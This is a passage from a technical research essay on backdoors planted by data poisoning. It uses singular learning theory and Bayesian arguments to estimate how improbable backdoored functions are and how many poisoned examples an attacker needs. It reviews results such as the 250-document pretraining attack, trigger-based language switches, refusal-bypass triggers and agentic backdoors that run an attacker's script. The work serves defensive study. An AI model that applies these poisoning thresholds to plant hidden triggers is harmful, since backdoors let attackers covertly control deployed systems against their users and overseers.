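Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers another way to compare two anchors. It studies models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the region around a single trained network. As the tolerance ε approaches zero, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum usually shrinks as

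V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

For example, with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross that extends along both axes. Its area shrinks more slowly, as ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. In general, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upward in all N directions, as it does in the disk example, and smaller if some directions are flat.

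Lau and colleagues don't measure the volume to estimate λ. They sample weights near the anchor with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step, and use a pull toward the anchor to keep the samples close. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the anchor),

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln n controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. If small disturbances barely raise the loss, λ̂ is small. The estimates were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theory gives the correct answer. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches produced a lower coefficient and better test accuracy.

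For a backdoor study, the coefficient λ would show how the number of extra bits a backdoor requires depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose a trigger detector adds ten directions in which the loss curves upward, which raises λ by 5. Each halving of ε then adds 5 bits to the backdoor's total. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 takes about 6.6 halvings and adds about 33 bits, if the formula holds over that whole range. The coefficient does not give the total itself, because the constants c for the two anchors may also differ. As with the KL test, the loss has to include triggered inputs, or λ will describe only the clean behavior.

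The radius-based estimates may be unable to detect this kind of difference. Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of N/2, the largest possible value, while published learning coefficients are smaller. To explain the gap, they suggest that the KL test has fewer flat directions than the loss, or that the normal distribution hides them. The shortfall in typical samples could also explain the gap. Almost every random direction has some steep components, so its radius grows with the square root of ε no matter how many other directions are flat. Raising that radius to the power N always gives a volume estimate that scales as ε^(N/2). If this is the cause, a clean anchor and a backdoored one would appear to have the same exponent even when their true coefficients differ.

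No published study seems to compare the learning coefficients of clean and backdoored networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues come closest. They use the same SGLD sampling around backdoored models, but calculate correlations between losses instead of λ.

### Thermodynamic integration

Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method, thermodynamic integration, as a way to check their estimates. It comes from physics, and it replaces the search for radii with a series of SGLD runs. Let C(θ) be the cost of weights θ, such as their KL divergence from the anchor, and define

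Z(β) = average of exp(−βC(θ)) over random weights θ.

When β is zero, every weight setting counts fully and Z is 1. As β increases, settings with a high cost count for less and less. Z then becomes a version of prior mass with a gradual boundary in place of a sharp cutoff. The appendix to *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) gives a short derivation of the key formula. Applied to Z, it says that the slope of ln Z at any β is minus the average cost of weights sampled at that β. Adding up the slopes gives

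ln Z(β₁) = −∫₀^β₁ (average cost at β) dβ.

For a network with one weight, a standard normal prior and a cost of θ²/2, the average cost at β is 1/(2(1 + β)). The area under this curve from β = 0 to β = 3 is ½ ln 4 nats (about 0.69), or one bit. To apply thermodynamic integration to a real network, a researcher would run SGLD at perhaps thirty values of β, record the average cost at each, and calculate the area from those points. Estimating the learning coefficient requires the average loss at only one value of β.

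The method doesn't depend on finding the right directions by chance or on measuring along straight lines, but it takes far more computation. Máté, Fleuret and Bereau (2024), in *Neural Thermodynamic Integration*, explain that this is because it has to sample many intermediate distributions, each of which must overlap sufficiently with the next. SGLD also has to run long enough to sample each distribution properly. Scherlis and Belrose say that sampling the full posterior of a deep network would take unrealistically long. Sampling only around one anchor should be easier, but it would again give a local volume.

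Thermodynamic integration could also measure the backdoor cost directly, without subtracting two huge numbers. Let C_K be the total loss when triggered images have their correct labels, and C_B the total loss when they have the attacker's labels. The clean images contribute the same amount to both. A series of runs with the cost (1 − t)C_K + tC_B, as t goes from 0 to 1, gradually changes the task from the clean rule to the backdoored one. At a fixed β, the difference between the two values of ln Z is

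ln Z_K − ln Z_B = β × ∫₀¹ (average of C_B − C_K at t) dt.

Dividing C_B − C_K by ln 2 gives the backdoor cost in bits, with the gradual boundary instead of accuracy thresholds. The loss on clean images cancels out of C_B − C_K, just as P(C) cancels out of the backdoor cost.

The difficult part would be the middle of the series, where the network has to gain or lose its trigger detector. If this happens abruptly, SGLD may keep sampling the old behavior long after the new one has become more probable. As with the guided walks, starting from both ends could reveal this problem. Runs that start from the clean anchor and raise t should give the same estimate as runs that start from the backdoored anchor and lower t.

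## Comparing the prior with what gradient descent learns from poisoned examples

Prior mass describes untrained networks, but attackers insert backdoors through training. Prior mass is easiest to relate to training for an ideal Bayesian learner, which draws its network from the posterior described in the first section. For this learner, the backdoor cost in bits determines how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

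### When one rule is cheaper than many exceptions

Suppose a network has to fit a training set of many clean examples and m poisoned ones. The clean rule gets the poisoned examples wrong. The network could fit them by adding a rule that gives the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present. It could instead memorize the m poisoned examples and follow the clean rule everywhere else, in which case it would still ignore the trigger on new inputs.

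Let the trigger rule make a function k bits less probable under the prior, and let each memorized exception make it c bits less probable. Both alternatives fit all the data, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds:

P(trigger rule | data) / P(memorizing | data) = 2^(−k) / 2^(−cm) = 2^(cm − k).

The trigger rule takes k bits to specify regardless of the number of poisoned examples, while memorizing m examples takes c bits for each one, so the two are equally probable when m = k/c. With illustrative figures of 2,000 bits for the rule and 40 bits per exception, that happens at 50 examples. With one fewer example, memorizing is about a trillion times as probable as the trigger rule, and with one more the ratio is reversed.

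Both alternatives fit the clean data equally well, so the number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. Under this formula, fifty poisoned examples are as effective among a billion clean examples as among a thousand.

Clean data could still have a small effect through c. To memorize an exception, a network has to distinguish it from the other examples, which takes about log₂ n bits for n examples. Making the dataset 43 times larger would add 5.4 bits per exception and lower the threshold from 50 examples to about 44, so more clean data would slightly help the attacker. Network size could also matter, since k and c both depend on it. In Madhow and Wang's constructions, both grow in proportion to the network's width, which would leave k/c unchanged, but those constructions give only upper limits on k and c.

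With an ordinary loss function, the learner can also accept the loss on the poisoned examples instead of fitting them. A classifier that gives the attacker's label a probability of 1 in 9,000 loses about 13 bits on each poisoned example. If this loss is smaller than the number of bits needed to memorize an example, it replaces c in the formula, and the threshold rises to about 154 examples.

### Simpler rules that ignore the trigger

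The derivation assumes that no simpler rule fits the poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a simpler rule does fit. They fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labeled 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A network can ignore the patch and still fit these data by labeling every digit from 0 to 4 as a 7.

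The test of whether the network had learned the trigger rule used images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added. The network labeled only 9.8% of them 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, which contradicted the simpler rule, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, which did not contradict that rule, lowered the figure to 6.2%.

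The same pattern appeared in a language model, Qwen3-8B. In each poisoned example, a user named Michael asked for a list of numbers, and a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German wrote the list. After training on 5,000 of these examples alone, the model never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 similar lists for other users mixed in, it answered him in German 72% of the time.

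Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a bell-curve prior on each coefficient. In their model, the prior acts like a stock of imaginary counterexamples: a of them against the idea that the task causes the behavior, and t against the idea that the trigger does. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, the model shows this share of the behavior when the trigger is present:

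L = 1 / [1 + t/n_p + t/(a + q·n_c)].

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. For the illustrative values a = 50 and t = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is.

The threshold k/c therefore applies once the clean data have ruled out simpler explanations. In pretraining this happens almost immediately, because ordinary text contradicts a rule such as "always write gibberish".

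### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of how the required number of poisoned examples changes with scale. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and trained every combination three times.

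The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less predictable. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

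Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, published curves showing that the outputs began to degrade after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents. For the two smaller model sizes, halving or doubling the amount of clean data hardly changed this point.

A second set of experiments used a trigger that switches the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They started from three different points in the model's original training, and four fully poisoned batches were enough each time.

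The results for fine-tuning were similar. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which the required number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the formula implies that a hundredfold larger dataset requires about 17% more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

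The derivation predicts a near-constant count of poisoned examples, but finding one is weak evidence that trained models behave like Bayesian learners. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, which would also produce a near-constant count.

The derivation also predicts that the count depends on the behavior, since a more complicated rule has a larger k. In *SilentCall* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent never learned a hidden tool-call backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. With 2,500 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on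 only 1.4% of triggered prompts. That model had gone through clean post-training, which may have weakened the backdoor, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that k was large.

### How much evidence 250 documents contain

The small number of poisoned documents implies that backdoors have a high prior probability only if each document provides few bits of evidence.

In the gibberish experiment, each poisoned document ends with 400 to 900 tokens (650 on average) drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A backdoored model can't predict which token comes next, so the best it can do is give every token the same probability. Its loss is then log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits per token. A model without the backdoor gives more probability to ordinary text, so its loss on the gibberish is higher. The difference between the two losses is the evidence for the backdoor.

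Suppose the difference is 10 bits per token. If it lasted for the whole passage, each document would provide 6,500 bits, and 250 documents would provide about 1.6 million. It probably doesn't last, because a language model assigns a higher probability to random tokens after reading several of them. If the difference disappears after ten tokens, each document provides 100 bits and all 250 provide 25,000. These inputs are guesses, but even the lower total is large.

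Memorizing the gibberish would save about 11,400 bits of loss per document, but storing that many random bits in the weights should reduce the prior probability by roughly as many bits. The backdoor's main alternative is therefore a model that doesn't fit the poisoned documents and so has a higher loss on them.

For a Bayesian learner, the attack succeeds when the evidence exceeds the backdoor cost. Success with 250 documents would then mean a backdoor cost below 25,000 bits on the lower estimate, or below 1.6 million bits on the higher one. Even on the lower estimate, the backdoored function could start out 2^20,000 times less probable than the clean rule and still become more probable after training. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that backdoored functions have high prior mass.

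The failure with 100 documents suggests instead that backdoored functions have extremely little prior mass. If the models were Bayesian learners, that mass would have to be below 2^-10,000, even on the lower estimate. But the attack could also have failed because training included too few steps on poisoned text.

### Where trained models differ from a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner considers all the data together, so the order of the examples and the learning rate make no difference. Souly and colleagues found that both matter in practice:

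| Change to training | Bayesian learner | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | No effect | Fewer poisoned examples needed: 20 instead of 90 when the rate was 16 times higher |
| More poisoned examples packed into each batch | No effect | More poisoned examples needed in total |
| 20 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning instead of the start | No effect | The attack failed at the end but worked at the start |
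| Further training on clean data | No effect if clean and backdoored models fit it equally well | The backdoor weakened, in some cases almost to nothing |

The last row is the most serious discrepancy, because it shows that gradient descent can gradually overwrite a response that the training data no longer reinforce.

The pretraining curves also rise more slowly than the derivation predicts. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after 100 to 125 poisoned documents and took roughly another 100 to level off. Even with the lower estimate of the evidence, each document multiplies a Bayesian learner's odds by 2^100, so it should switch within a document or two. Partial versions of the backdoor, which raise perplexity less, might explain some of the gradual rise.

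The choice of optimizer matters too. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain SGD in a version of their German experiment that used Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor never appeared. Training started from the same model and used the same kind of data in both cases, so a difference in the prior can't explain the result.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD approximately samples a "tempered" Bayesian posterior: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly across weight space. In this posterior, a temperature controls how much the loss counts relative to volume. The temperature rises with the learning rate, so at higher rates the data should count for less and an attacker should need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues instead found that attackers needed fewer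 poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

A likely explanation is that their fine-tuning runs stopped long before reaching equilibrium, and a higher learning rate brought them closer to it. Even very long training might not remove the discrepancy. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that training with added noise eventually samples the posterior, but gradient descent without noise can settle on a different distribution from the one obtained by letting the noise shrink to zero at equilibrium.

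### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested the Bayesian account directly on small classifiers. For the even-or-odd digit task described earlier, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units up to a million times on the same 10,000 images. Each run started with new initial weights and stopped after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors. They counted how often each labeling of the 100 test images occurred. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior of an infinitely wide network.

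SGD and posterior sampling mostly produced the same labelings. The 913 labelings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. For the most common labelings, the two probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

The optimizer's probabilities matched the posterior's less closely when the training settings changed. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because the two sets of probabilities still correlated strongly.

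Another of their experiments is closer to poisoning. They randomized 20% of the training labels and repeated the comparison with 50 test images. The labelings found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the optimizer's, so gradient descent mostly found functions that the posterior rarely produces. Trained networks also had a higher test error, 13.4% compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

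Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in the posterior. On clean data, a few functions have far more volume than all the others, so almost any search is likely to find them. With noisy labels, no small group dominates, so the result depends more on the details of the search. An attack that poisons 50 of 10,000 examples corrupts far fewer labels than this experiment did, and the shared trigger makes those labels follow a pattern. The agreement might therefore hold, but nobody appears to have run the comparison with a trigger.

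Later work also challenged the match on clean data. Peleg and Hein, and then Pakman and colleagues, found that gradient descent generalizes considerably better than random sampling when the training sets are small. Mingard and colleagues used much larger sets and found a closer match as the number of training images grew from 1,000 to 20,000, consistent with the trend Pakman and colleagues found.

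Pakman and colleagues also object that the volume hypothesis is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because whether a function "generalizes well" depends on the test data as well as the training set. They prefer to start from the prior's bias toward simple functions and treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence. Their objection applies to a claim like "backdoors are rare because they generalize badly", since a backdoored network generalizes well on clean test images. It doesn't affect the backdoor cost, which compares events that the researcher defines in advance.

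Mingard and colleagues could compare only functions common enough to appear in their samples, which is a more practical limitation for backdoors. A backdoored function that is 2,000 bits less probable than the clean rule would never appear among a million networks trained on clean data. Agreement on common functions doesn't establish that SGD and the posterior agree on such rare ones.

### Frozen and learned features

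The posterior samples came from an infinitely wide network, whose hidden units do not adapt to the data. Ordinary training changes those units, and Seddik and Seddik show why that could make backdoors easier to learn. They study a single neuron with a quadratic term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + b.

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The points in each class follow a normal distribution. The attacker takes a fraction p of one class, moves those points a distance α (the trigger's strength) in the trigger direction, and relabels them as the other class. The question is how large α must be for the attack to reach a given success rate.

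With frozen features, β is zero and the neuron is a linear classifier. The poisoned points give the neuron a weight proportional to pα in the trigger direction. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger changes the output in proportion to pα². To keep this effect constant as p falls, α has to grow as p^(−1/2).

With learned features, the vector u points in the trigger direction and training sets β in proportion to pα². The neuron squares a triggered input's distance along u, which contributes another factor of α². The total effect is proportional to pα⁴, so α only has to grow as p^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant. If the attacker poisons 10,000 times fewer examples, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger with frozen features but only 10 times stronger with learned ones.

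Seddik and Seddik fitted bell curves to pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained the neuron on points drawn from them, and found exponents close to the predicted values. On MNIST, with 1% of the data poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with frozen ones. They also trained ordinary networks on the three datasets. Those that learned features needed a weaker trigger than those with frozen features at every poisoned fraction tested.

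Their result does not by itself explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because p is the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 43-fold, for example from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the trigger has to become about 2.6 times stronger with learned features and 6.6 times stronger with frozen features. They also assume, rather than derive, that u points in the trigger direction. When they trained u by gradient descent along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

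### Why infinite-width estimates may be too pessimistic for attackers

An infinite-width estimate could therefore exaggerate how hard a backdoor is to learn. It may underestimate the prior mass of backdoored functions, since it leaves out the finite networks with dedicated detector units discussed earlier. It also doesn't account for gradient descent building a detector during training, so it may overestimate how many poisoned examples the attacker needs.

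The formulas of Seddik and Seddik suggest how large the second effect could be. With 93% clean accuracy, a target attack success rate of 90%, and one poisoned example for every 10,000 in the attacked class, the model with frozen features needs a trigger about 13 times as strong as the model with learned features does.

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD on real networks with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of gradient descent in very wide networks whose features stay frozen. The average test errors were similar, at 1.69% for the kernel and 1.88% for SGD. But labelings that the kernel never produced in ten million samples accounted for about a third of SGD's probability. The researchers had not yet explained this gap but suspected the kernel's infinitesimal learning rate, so frozen features may not be the cause. The comparison does show that an approximation can closely match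 average accuracy while missing many of the functions that training finds.

### Testing whether the prior predicts the number of poisoned examples

A direct test would take many triggers on one small network and measure, for each, the prior probability of the backdoored function and the number of poisoned examples gradient descent needs to learn it. If prior probability matters for training, less probable functions should need more poisoned examples.

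The network could have 12 binary inputs and one hidden layer. The clean rule would use the first six inputs, and the other six would supply the triggers. A trigger might be one input being on, two or three particular inputs all being on, or exactly one of two inputs being on. Splitting or a Wang-Landau walk could estimate k for each trigger, even when k is 100 bits or more. Applying the same method to exceptions that share no trigger would give c.

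The researcher would then train the network from ordinary initial weights with different numbers of poisoned examples, repeating each setting with many random seeds. For each trigger, they would record the smallest number of poisoned examples at which half the runs reach a 90% attack success rate on triggered inputs not used in training. Testing 40 triggers with 12 counts and 50 seeds would require 24,000 training runs, which would take less than seven hours at one second each. The clean data should include many inputs similar to the poisoned ones but without the trigger, to prevent the network from learning the kind of simpler rule that Clarke and colleagues found.

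The derivation predicts that this count is about k/c. If c is 5 bits, triggers with k between 20 and 200 bits should need between 4 and 40 poisoned examples. A plot of the count against k should be a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1/c. A straight line with a different slope would suggest that training weights evidence differently from Bayes' rule but still ranks triggers by their prior mass. If the points scatter widely, the prior is a poor guide to what gradient descent learns.

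A correlation could also arise because conspicuous triggers are both more probable under the prior and easier to learn. The set should therefore include triggers that are equally common among the inputs but differ in how much of a network is needed to detect them. "Input 7 is on" and "exactly one of inputs 7 and 8 is on" are both true for half of all inputs, but a single neuron can detect the first and not the second. Triggers that depend on whether an odd number of inputs are on would be an especially hard test, because gradient descent can have great difficulty learning such rules even when they are short to describe.

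Repeating the training with the hidden layer frozen at its initial weights would isolate the effect of feature learning. If the infinite-width estimate predicts the counts for frozen networks but overestimates them for fully trained ones, this would support the explanation based on Seddik and Seddik's model. Changing the learning rate and the optimizer would show whether the triggers keep the same ranking when the counts change.
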